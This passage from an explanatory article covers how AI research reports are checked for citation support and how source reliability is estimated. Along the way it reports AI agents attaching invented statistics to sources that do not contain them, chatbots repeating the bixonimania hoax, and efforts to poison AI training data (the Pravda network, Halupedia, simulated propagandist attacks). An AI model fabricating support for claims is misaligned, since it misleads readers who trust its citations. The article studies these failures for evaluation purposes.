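Several choices in the method could make the models look worse than they are. The judge of relevance was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the judge of factual support, but their pseudocode passes the same fetched text to both, so the limit may have applied to both. If it did, a fact from page six of a scientific paper would count as unsupported even if the model had reported it accurately. Relevance scores would stay high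 because the opening of a page usually reveals its topic, so the limit could help explain why they found high relevance but low support.

The support judge also gave a fact a score of zero if the source contradicted it, if the source did not contain it, or if the judge was uncertain. GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% therefore does not mean that more than half of its statements were false, or even that its sources contradicted more than half of them.

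A third choice was to apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. In a four-sentence paragraph with one citation at the end, the first sentence might introduce the subject, the second might be the model's own inference, and the last two might report what the source found. That paragraph would score 50%, although a reader who took the citation to cover only the last sentence would find nothing wrong. The program also judged each source separately, so a sentence that combined one fact from each of two sources could fail against both.

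Under one rule, the judge accepted facts that were only "consistent" with the source. This favoured the models because consistency is a weaker requirement than support. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but do not report how often they agreed with them.

These choices were the same at every search limit, so they can explain the decline only if the reports themselves changed, which may well have happened. More searching could lead to longer paragraphs with fewer citations, or to more facts taken from deep inside long documents. Either would lower the score even if the model made no errors.

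The size of the decline is also doubtful because the paper does not give the number of citations scored at each limit. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two tool calls would fit 11 supported citations out of 14. If the sample was that small, the true rate could be anywhere from 52% to 92%. Of the 62-point fall, 33 points come between 2 and 10 tool calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and 20 between 100 and 150.

The main test does not match the depth experiment either. Frontier models made 73 to 211 tool calls in the main test, where GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%. In the depth experiment, with limits of 70 to 150 calls, it scored 17% to 37%. The paper lists 130 questions, but its main results may rest on fewer reports. A success rate of 83.3% is impossible with 130, while all the published success rates are possible with 30.

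Both models declined, and Opus 4.6 declined fairly steadily, so the direction of the effect is credible. The GPT-5.4 figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

### Why other measurements differ

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 research tasks that supplied some of the questions for the PwC test, gives much higher scores. A language model pairs each statement with the web address cited for it, removes duplicates and judges whether the page supports the statement. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) defines the two measures based on these judgements. Citation accuracy is the share of supported pairs in each report, averaged over all reports. "Effective citations" is the average number of supported pairs per report. If one report has 80 supported pairs out of 100 and another has 10 out of 10, citation accuracy is 90% and there are 45 effective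 citations per report.

According to Rao and colleagues, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for Claude with ordinary search. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent averaged 111 effective citations, far more than any other system, but was less accurate than Perplexity's agent. The gap between OpenAI's agent and Claude is consistent with the search-depth experiment, though the two systems also use different models.

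These 2025 systems are older than most of the models tested at PwC, so their higher scores probably reflect the counting method rather than better citations. DeepResearch Bench ignores sentences without a citation, while the PwC program assigns them the next citation it finds.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, show how much a single system's score depends on what is counted. They scored the reports that AI-Q, an open-source research agent from Nvidia, wrote for 50 DeepResearch Bench questions. They found that 87.6% of the citations fitted their sentences, while 64.5% of the sentences that needed a citation were supported by the citations given. Anyone comparing two published figures should first check which of these rates each one measures.

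*DRACO* (2026) doesn't answer either question. The benchmark has 100 difficult tasks based on requests to Perplexity's research agent. Its authors work with Perplexity, and Perplexity's agent came first with 70.5% overall. Rao and colleagues report that the best system reached only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The citation quality score mainly rewards a report for citing the primary sources that experts expected, and a report can cite all of those sources while misstating what they say.

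*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 40 tasks. For evidence, ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86.1 out of 100, Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 69.6, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46.1. The evidence score covers both the quality of the sources and their support for the claims, and it comes partly from comparing reports with one another, so 86.1 does not mean that 86% of the claims had support. It is also the least reliable score in the benchmark, because people and the automated judge agreed less often on evidence than on any other quality. For 80 pairs of reports, they agreed on which had the better evidence, or that the two were equal, in only 59% of cases.

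### Tracing an error through an agent

A deep research agent usually consists of several language-model agents that pass text to one another. In AI-Q, a planner outlines the report, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final text. Any of these agents could introduce an unsupported claim.

When a sentence's citations do not support it, Hirsch and colleagues work backwards to find where the error arose. They first examine everything the orchestrator received. If nothing there fully supports the sentence, the orchestrator added something of its own. If there is support, but the orchestrator took it from uncited text, dropped the citation or kept only some of the needed citations, it made a citation error. If the orchestrator passed on the content and citations correctly, they apply the same test to the agent that wrote the supporting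 text, and so on back to the original web page.

The study applied this method to AI-Q and two other leading open-source systems, using 20 questions. The last column below is a rough calculation from the first two.

| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Share of errors that are unsupported additions | Unsupported additions per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13 |
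| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88 |

MS-Agent's citations supported its claims half as often as AI-Q's did, but MS-Agent probably made fewer unsupported additions. Most of its errors were citation errors, and some of its citations pointed to the system's internal notes instead of the original sources. Readers cannot check the sentences that cite those notes, but the content may still come from a real page. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, repeatedly attached made-up statistics to sources that did not contain them. A low support score can therefore result from faulty citations or invented facts, which need different remedies.

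In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors traced in the final reports started with the orchestrator, 14.8% with a researcher, and none with the planner. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator and the agent that drafts chapters each caused about half. All the errors in TrajectoryKit started with the orchestrator.

The 84.7% figure for AI-Q's orchestrator is surprising because the researchers made mistakes in 71% of their sampled sentences, compared with 31% for the orchestrator. One reason is that the orchestrator does not use every note. The method also stops at the first error it finds when tracing backwards. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator, so 84.7% probably overstates the orchestrator's share.

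Agents made mistakes much less often when they handled one document at a time. Extracts and summaries of single documents had error rates between 1% and 15%, compared with 62% for AI-Q's summaries of all the documents a search found. This supports the idea that models confuse sources when they combine many of them, which would also help explain the decline with search depth.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the web pages instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to just under 70%, but the standard errors are about four percentage points, so chance could account for the gains. The extracts look more promising because they also raised the share of citations that fitted their sentences from 87.6% to 94.1%.

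A language model gave the verdicts in the study. On 50 sentences, it chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time. It reads the page text saved while the agent was working, which would suit any checker because a paywall or a later edit then cannot make a good citation look bad.

### Medicine

A medical answer makes many specific claims, and one unsupported dose or risk can matter more than the rest of the answer. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 common medical questions. Their program, SourceCheckup, produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, which covers an earlier version, explains that the program splits each answer into statements and has GPT-4 compare them with the sources provided. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus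 of a group of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one of them. The unsupported statements were therefore concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. A reader who finds one unsupported statement in an answer has more reason to doubt the others.

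GPT-4o is now several generations old. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports on a newer study, in which Shin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash use web search to write 270 cardiology reviews. The reviews contained 8,050 references. Problems were found in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references and just over 29% of those from each of the other two models. Only 0.6% of the problematic references were pure fabrications, while 77% had a valid PubMed identifier that led to a different article from the one cited.

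The article describes a comparison of references with PubMed records, which did not check whether the papers supported the claims. It nevertheless presents these errors as real papers cited for claims they never made. Such errors can still mislead a claim checker. If the software fetches the source by identifier, it will check the claim against the wrong article and report that the claim is unsupported, even if the paper named in the reference supports it. Before judging the claim, the software should compare the fetched article's title with the title in the reference.

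### News

The largest test on news used journalists instead of an AI judge. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the answers in 14 languages.

AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. The sourcing figure includes answers that named no source, so it is broader than a rate of unsupported citations.

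Gemini raised the averages considerably. EBU (2025) found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

The results were somewhat better than those of an earlier BBC study, but the EBU warns that the two cannot be compared directly because the first covered only one publisher. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures at a United Nations event in July 2026, which suggests that it had no newer ones. Full Fact's ten-week test is more recent, but it used only 22 questions on British topics, so it cannot show whether the assistants now represent their news sources more faithfully.

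## Judging whether a source can be trusted

An AI model can cite a real document accurately and still misinform the reader because the document is worthless. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, created such documents to test whether AI systems would repeat a made-up disease. She and her team invented bixonimania, a pink discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens.

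### A disease that does not exist

The team put out two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes software that detects the disease with 92% accuracy and calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and names the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder. The lead author of both, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser", does not exist.

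A specialist could have recognized both preprints as fake without the jokes, from their errors and implausible results. Both define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. The trial reports results for skin types Q and Z, but the scale runs from I to VI. Its two groups rated their own eyelids at 7 and 4 out of 10 before the trial began, a gap that random allocation of a hundred people would almost never produce. Neither abstract admits that the work is invented, so a system that reads only abstracts would miss the admissions elsewhere in the text.

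In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini blamed it on too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Futurism reports that Perplexity's search engine also treated it as real. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named bixonimania. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, she told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*). They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. These examples show that chatbots can pass on such a hoax, but not how often they do.

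Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how false information gets into training data, but a chatbot that answered in April 2024 had most likely found the pages by searching. The first blog post appeared in mid-March and the first preprint on 26 April, and a model's training data usually ends months before its release. The difference matters for preventing such errors because a developer can block a bad page from search results within hours but cannot easily remove its content from a trained model.

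The hoax then reached *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal. In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of dark circles around the eyes and wrote that research on its mechanism was under way. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made the chatbots treat the disease as better established.

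*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* reported on the experiment a week later. On 10 April, the preprint server withdrew the trial credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), after almost two years online. ChatGPT's answers were still inconsistent in 2026. According to Futurism, one answer to *Nature* described bixonimania as probably made up, and another a few days later described it as real.

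### Trusting an outlet and trusting a statement

*Social web and Wikipedia* (2025) uses the term "epistemic trust" for the trust people need when they can learn something about the world only by believing others. Whether a source deserves this trust depends on whether it was in a position to know, what it gains from being believed, how it handles its errors, whether it relies on other sources, and whether its evidence fits the claim. Two sentences in the same article can differ on these points, as in the article by Banchhor and colleagues.

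| | Statements about its 250 patients | Statement about bixonimania |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | The researchers examined the patients | They report no cases and cite someone else |
| Incentives | Credit for a publication, no product to sell | The same |
| Correction record | Retracted after 16 months | The same |
| Independence | Data from their own hospital | Depends entirely on the Gothenburg hoax |
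| Fit to the claim | Good for patients at one hospital in India | None, since the disease does not exist |

The false sentence suggests that nobody on the team read the cited preprint carefully. That is a reason to trust the rest of the article less, though it does not prove that the patient data are wrong.

A biased source can also be the right one to cite when it fits the claim. The website of DeepRest, the decaffeinated coffee company from the opening example, is excellent evidence of what the company promises, but poor evidence that the coffee works.

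How quickly and openly an outlet responds when someone points out a mistake is better evidence of its reliability than the number of corrections it has published. A low retraction rate can mean that a journal publishes few bad papers or that it finds few of them. An outlet that has never corrected anything is more likely to be ignoring its errors than to have made none.

Even a reliable accuracy figure for an outlet would not show how accurate it is on harder questions. Suppose a news site publishes 1,000 statements and 95% of them are true. If 900 are routine facts such as names and dates, and 99% of those are true, then only 59 of the 100 harder statements are true. A reader who relies on one of the harder statements faces a 41% chance of error, compared with 5% for the site overall.

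### Lists, ratings and reputation

The simplest way to judge an outlet is to look it up in an existing list of ratings. Wikipedia's editors keep one for "perennial sources", the outlets whose reliability they have debated repeatedly, with grades from generally reliable to deprecated. The better entries each cover only part of an outlet. For example, the editors treat articles by *Forbes* staff as generally reliable and those by its outside contributors as generally unreliable.

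NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, has journalists score each site against fixed criteria, including its editorial standards, correction policy and openness about who runs it. Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service, grades outlets as high, medium or low in credibility, based on their factual accuracy, political bias, traffic and age. An accurate site can therefore lose marks for being partisan, new or little read. The service's separate accuracy rating is more useful to someone who only wants to know whether a site's facts are right.

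American conservatives accuse both NewsGuard and Wikipedia's editors of marking down right-leaning outlets, and NewsGuard denies it. Comparing average scores cannot settle the dispute, because a fair rater would also give right-leaning outlets lower average scores if they published more false stories. A better test is to check individual ratings to see whether the rater applied the published criteria the same way to outlets on both sides.

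Lists also cover established outlets far better than new blogs or individual preprints. A single grade for a preprint server would not help a reader judge claims about bixonimania, because the server hosts genuine research too.

Professional fact-checkers judge unlisted sources by lateral reading, which means leaving the unfamiliar page almost at once and searching for what others have written about its publisher and author. This would have worked quickly here, because the preprints credit their research to Asteria Horizon University, which exists only in the hoax and is spelled two ways in the first preprint. Lateral reading fails when the other pages repeat the source's own publicity, or when many people link to a site because it is entertaining.

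### Estimating accuracy from the facts themselves

Another approach is to judge a source by how often it gets its facts right, rather than by its reputation. This is circular, because we need to know the facts to tell which sources are accurate, but we need accurate sources to learn the facts. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method that estimates the facts and the accuracy of the sources together.

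Suppose a question has one right answer and n wrong ones. A source with accuracy A gives the right answer with probability A and any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − A)/n. The source is therefore nA/(1 − A) times as likely to give an answer if that answer is true as it would be if a different one were true. For independent sources these factors multiply, so their logarithms add up:

score of an answer = the sum of ln(nA/(1 − A)) over all sources that give it

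Suppose three websites, each with an accuracy of 0.6, date a company's founding to 1987, while one with an accuracy of 0.95 dates it to 1978. Let n be 10.

| | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One site with accuracy 0.6 | 10 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 15 | 2.7 |
| Three independent sites with accuracy 0.6 | 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 | 8.1 |
| One site with accuracy 0.95 | 10 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 190 | 5.2 |

The three weaker sites have the higher combined score, and the formula gives 1987 a probability of 94%. But if two of them copied the date from the third, the three count as one source. Their score then drops to 2.7, and 1978 becomes the more likely date, at 89%.

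Usually nobody knows who copied from whom, so the method counts each suspected copy as a fraction of a vote. If there is a 50% chance that any two of the three sites are linked, and copiers copy 80% of their data, the sites count as 1, 0.6 and 0.36 votes. Their total score is then 5.3, almost equal to the accurate site's.

Shared mistakes are the best evidence of copying. Two careful sources will often agree on the truth, but they rarely make the same error independently. Dong and colleagues give a formula for the odds that one site copied another. With an error rate of 20%, ten possible wrong answers and copiers that take 80% of their data from the other site, each shared error multiplies those odds by 40. Each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

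The program starts by assuming that all sources are equally accurate. It looks for copying, scores the answers, recalculates each source's accuracy as the average probability of its answers, and repeats these steps until the figures stop changing.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on listings from 877 online bookstores that often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

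| Method | Author lists correct (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 71 |
| Weighting stores by accuracy | 79 |
| Discounting copies | 83 |
| Both | 87 |
| Both, with partial credit for similar lists | 89 |

The last two rows differ by only two books, but the improvement over a simple majority is clear. A vote among the ten stores that others seemed to copy most got just 58 right, so those stores were not especially reliable. In simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy without looking for copies did worse than a simple majority. Because the copiers agreed with one another, the program rated them as accurate and gave their errors more weight with each round.

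### From bookstores to the whole web

Six years later, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied the idea to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple facts, such as Barack Obama's nationality, from more than two billion pages. The programs made far more errors than the pages did. In the paper's worked example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two do not mention it, but the programs misread the pages so often that the two answers tie at twelve readings each. The method therefore estimates the accuracy of each page and each program separately. Any AI system that rates sources by reading them faces the same problem, because it may count its own misreadings as the source's errors.

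The team obtained accuracy scores for 5.6 million websites and compared them with PageRank, Google's measure of how many links, especially from well-linked pages, lead to a page. The two measures were almost unrelated. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked by hand 100 sites with very high accuracy scores and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reader or search engine that relies on popularity would pass over most of these trustworthy sites.

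Most of the other 15 sites failed because their facts were trivial. A site about Hindi films can earn a high score by repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi. The method also works only on facts that programs can extract in a fixed form, and accuracy about birthplaces is weak evidence of accuracy about drug risks. Most importantly, Dong and colleagues left copy detection, the safeguard that had helped most in the bookstore test, out of the web-scale version because nobody had managed to do it across billions of pages.

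The program would also have wrongly rated bixonimania as probably real. If only one source makes a claim and nobody disputes it, the formula gives the claim a probability equal to the source's accuracy. An unknown site starts at 0.8, so the claim that bixonimania exists would have started at 80%. Once the *Cureus* article repeated it, the program would have treated the two sources as independent, each with an accuracy of 0.8, and raised the probability to 99%. It cannot recognise copying from a single shared claim. A human reader could have spotted the copying immediately, because the article cites its source for the claim.

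### How language models judge credibility

A chatbot with search uses none of these methods explicitly, so its judgement of sources has to be inferred from which pages it follows.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected 238 disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with real web pages arguing for each side. They gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and recorded which passage its answer agreed with. When they edited the passages, adding scientific references or changing the tone had little effect or made a passage less convincing. Adding a line at the top to state that the text was about the question made it noticeably more convincing.

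The researchers withheld web addresses and publication dates, so the models could judge the writing but not the publisher. The models gave little weight to references, which is partly defensible because anyone can add a reference and the models could not look it up. The study used models from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 2, and current ones may behave differently. The more lasting lesson is that the models' ratings of how convincing a passage was had little to do with which passages they followed, so asking a chatbot whether it trusts a page may not reveal how much the page influences its answers.

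*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested whether models become less confident when they receive evidence against the right answer. Confidence tended to fall, but not by a statistically significant amount. This result could reflect good judgement if the model already had solid knowledge, or a fault if the new evidence was strong. A test cannot distinguish between these explanations unless it varies the reliability of the source.

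*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings of whole news outlets with human ratings. The models read the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites and classified each site as reliable or unreliable, without being given a definition of either term. They agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rates unreliable, but agreed less often on those it rates reliable. GPT-4o mini, the strictest model, labelled 33% of the reliable sites unreliable. The models also matched more than 90% of Media Bias/Fact Check's high and low ratings. They differed from each other on sites with a medium rating, where GPT-4o mini labelled 75% unreliable and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half.

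A model with a false-positive rate of 33% would make a poor filter. If 100 of 1,000 sites are unreliable and the model catches 97 of them, it also rejects 297 of the 900 reliable ones, so only about a quarter of the sites it rejects are unreliable.

All three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites than with centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues looked only at sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, so a real difference in quality between left and right probably doesn't explain the gap. The models judged right-leaning outlets more harshly than NewsGuard did, and conservatives already consider NewsGuard too harsh. The smallest group contained only 40 sites, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

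When asked which words on a homepage had determined their answer, the models often listed "Trump", "Biden" or "deep state" for unreliable sites, and two of them often listed "local news" for reliable ones. Such words may well correlate with quality on average, but a careful report on conspiracy theories also contains words like "deep state", and a fraudulent site can easily add a local news section. A homepage also does not show whether the site's stories are true. The models may partly have recognised the outlets' names and repeated what their training text contained about their reputations, in which case the test measured memory more than judgement.

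These experiments all used old models. The newer tests by Fan and colleagues and in *DRACO* examined which kinds of source AI search tools cite, but not whether a model can recognise a fraudulent one. A research paper is usually closer to the evidence than an encyclopaedia, but a tool that trusts a document because it looks like a research paper can be fooled, as happened with bixonimania.

### Polluted and circular sources

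False reports spread from one source to the next long before chatbots existed. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time. The bankruptcy story began when an accurate article from 2002 resurfaced in 2008 and looked new. Checking the article's original date would have caught the error, but rating the newspaper's reliability would not.

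Some people pollute the web deliberately. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, republishes far more propaganda than its few human readers would explain, and researchers suspect it is meant for the crawlers that collect text for AI systems. Halupedia, an online encyclopaedia launched in 2026, began as a way to contaminate training data. A language model writes each article, with invented scholars and citations, when somebody first clicks a link to it.

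In 2009, Dong and colleagues simulated a propagandist's attacks on a set of 25 honest sources, 20 of which copied from the other five. The attacking sites all gave the same false answer to a chosen question. The number of sites needed to get that answer accepted depended greatly on what they did on other questions.

| Attackers' behaviour on other questions | Attackers needed |
|---|---|
| Exact copies of one attacker, whether or not it is accurate elsewhere | More than 1,000 to change one fact |
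| Half copied and half random, from an attacker that is wrong half the time | 6 to change one fact |
| 80% copied and 20% random, from an attacker that is always right elsewhere | 4 to change one fact, more than 700 to change five |

Simply repeating a false claim across many sites fails because the program detects the copies. A few sites that vary their content and are mostly accurate can succeed, especially if they give false information about only one thing. Rewording the same story with a language model would get past a simpler filter that looks for duplicate text, but not this method, because it compares facts rather than wording.

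Articles can also quote invented people. In 2025, *Wired* and *Business Insider* removed articles by a supposed freelancer, Margaux Blanchard, after the trade publication *Press Gazette* raised doubts about whether she and people she quoted existed. A chatbot can quote such an article accurately and still pass on an invented expert. The outlet's reputation makes the error harder to spot, so a reader who needs the expert's opinion should look for the person's work outside the article.

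Human authors can introduce hoaxes into the scientific record without AI. One case report describes a healthy young man with a displaced heart, or "tin man syndrome". The case came from an April Fools' joke, and its author admitted that the report was fake, according to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*. Retraction Watch (2025) lists five more case reports with the same corresponding author that were retracted along with it. An editor had written that the concerns about those five were "not enough on their own". They carried more weight once the author had admitted to inventing a case, so in this instance the author's record was a better guide than the journal's reputation to whether the reports could be trusted.

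Software can easily check whether a paper has been retracted, since Crossref distributes Retraction Watch's retraction database for free. Every checker should do this, but it works only after somebody has noticed the problem. The *Cureus* article would have passed this check for 16 months. Retracting an article also does not remove its claims from papers that had already cited it, web pages that summarised it or models trained on it.

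AI-written text makes such chains longer and harder to see. A chatbot repeats a claim from a preprint, someone copies the answer into an article, and another chatbot later cites the article. Each step adds a page that looks like independent confirmation, and few of the pages mention that the claim came from a chatbot. Ghost references accumulate citations in much the same way. Osmanovic Thunström sees the rise in fake references as a sign that researchers increasingly rely on AI without reading the works they cite.

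Counting the pages that repeat a claim is therefore a poor way to test it. A better way is to follow the references back to the original observations and count how many are separate. Ten news stories about one clinical trial amount to one piece of evidence, however reputable the outlets, while two small trials in different hospitals amount to two. For bixonimania, the blog posts, preprints, journal article and chatbots' answers all lead back to a single team in Gothenburg, which had observed no patients.

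## Checking claims that come with no source

Many sentences in AI-written text, such as the claim in the opening example that coffee is native to Brazil, cite no source. A checker must then find evidence itself, usually on the web or in an encyclopaedia.

### One paragraph, six steps

Most systems for this follow roughly the same six steps. The short answer below, invented for illustration, shows how they work.

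> The Eiffel Tower, the most elegant building in Paris, opened in 1889 at a height of about 300 metres. It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930, when the Empire State Building took the record. Its permit allowed it to stand for only 20 years.

The answer contains one factual error. The Chrysler Building took the record in 1930, and the Empire State Building opened a year later.

| Step | Correct result | Typical failure |
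|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose claims worth checking | Skip "most elegant", which is a matter of taste | The checker finds a travel site that agrees and marks the opinion "supported" |
| 2. Split the text into atomic claims | Five claims: opening year, height, record until 1930, new record holder, permit | The checker reduces the fourth claim to "The Empire State Building is taller than the Eiffel Tower", which is true, so the error disappears |
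| 3. Make each claim understandable alone | "The Eiffel Tower's permit allowed it to stand for only 20 years" | The checker takes "its" to mean the Empire State Building and rejects a true claim |
| 4. Search for evidence | Find the height in 1889 | The search returns today's height of 330 metres, which seems to contradict a correct figure |
| 5. Reach a verdict | A page naming the Chrysler Building as the new record holder contradicts the fourth claim | The page does not mention the Empire State Building, so the checker answers "not enough evidence" |
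| 6. Combine the verdicts | Four claims supported and one contradicted, with the false one marked | The checker reports "80% accurate", and the reader cannot tell which sentence is wrong |

These failures add up. If a checker is right 95% of the time at each of the first five steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will handle only about 77% of claims correctly at all five.

The first step is important for long reports because checking every claim takes a lot of work. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) tells its checker to focus on key statements that outside sources can confirm or refute, especially those involving numbers, dates, places, events or people. This is sensible, but it could lead the checker to skip a vague claim that matters more, such as "the drug is safe in pregnancy".

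### FEVER, FActScore and SAFE

The usual three verdicts, and much of the procedure, come from a dataset presented in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote 185,445 short claims by taking facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info" and marked the sentences that justified the first two verdicts.

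The annotation guidelines called for caution. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can have two nationalities. Without more explicit evidence, the right label is "not enough info".

The first program the team tested on FEVER looked for pages that shared distinctive words with the claim, picked the most similar sentences and used a model to compare them with the claim. It reached the right verdict for 50.9% of claims. When "supported" and "refuted" verdicts counted only if the program had also found the right evidence, its score fell to 31.9%. A program that always answered "not enough info" would have scored 33.3%, because a third of the test claims had that label and needed no evidence.

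Later programs did much better, partly because they could judge a claim by its wording instead of checking the evidence. According to *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022), Schuster and colleagues found that claims containing a negation were usually false. A program that read only the claim could therefore do as well as one that also read the evidence.

FEVER's claims are single short sentences, while chatbots write paragraphs that mix truth and error. In ChatGPT's biographies of 2023, the average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences combined supported and unsupported ones. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore scored each text by the share of its atomic claims that a chosen source supports:

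precision = S / (S + N)

An answer's precision is the percentage of its claims that are supported. For example, a paragraph about the Eiffel Tower with four supported claims and one unsupported claim has a precision of 80%. A model's FActScore is the average precision of its answers, excluding questions it declined to answer.

Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people and had freelancers check them against Wikipedia, at a cost of $4 per biography. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in a biography by InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. Accuracy was lower for little-known people and towards the end of each biography.

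The score weights all claims equally, so a wrong birthplace counts as much as a false criminal conviction. It also counts "unsupported" claims as errors, although the source may be incomplete. The researchers examined 30 unsupported claims by Perplexity and found that seven had received that label mostly because Wikipedia left out details, such as an actor's donations to charity.

A text can also earn a perfect score by containing a single safe fact. SAFE, a checker that Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, addresses this by also rewarding the number of supported claims, up to a limit K. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of score:

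recall at K = the smaller of S/K and 1

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

This "recall" measures how much correct information a text contains, not how many errors a checker catches. Suppose K is 64. A cautious answer with 10 supported claims and no unsupported ones has a precision of 100% but a recall of 16%, so its F1 is 0.27. An answer with 60 supported and 12 unsupported claims has a precision of 83% and a recall of 94%, so its F1 is 0.88. The score is suited to comparing how informative models are, but a doctor might well prefer the first answer because it has no unsupported claims.

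SAFE splits a text into atomic claims, runs several Google searches for each and judges the claim from the short extracts in the search results. Wei and colleagues compared its verdicts with the freelancers' labels from the FActScore study and found that they agreed on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. SAFE cost $0.19 per text, compared with $4 for the freelancers. With about 34 claims per text, SAFE cost roughly half a cent per claim.

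The comparison favours SAFE somewhat, because the freelancers could use only Wikipedia while SAFE searched the whole web. If the 100 disagreements were typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the claims (24% of the 28% in dispute), plus any that both SAFE and the freelancers got wrong. The claims also concerned simple biographical facts, which search extracts often contain.

### Evidence can make a checker worse

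Newer benchmarks use claims that people have made. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ran the same checkers on four of them. AVeriTeC contains real-world claims that a checker must compare with web pages. SciFact contains expert-written claims about biomedical research. ClimateCheck pairs social media posts about the climate with a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts, and ClimateFEVER compares climate claims with Wikipedia.

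The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. The first row is for a simple statistical program that uses only the words of the claim. AIC CTU and SANCTUARY came first and second in AVeriTeC's 2025 competition.

| | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
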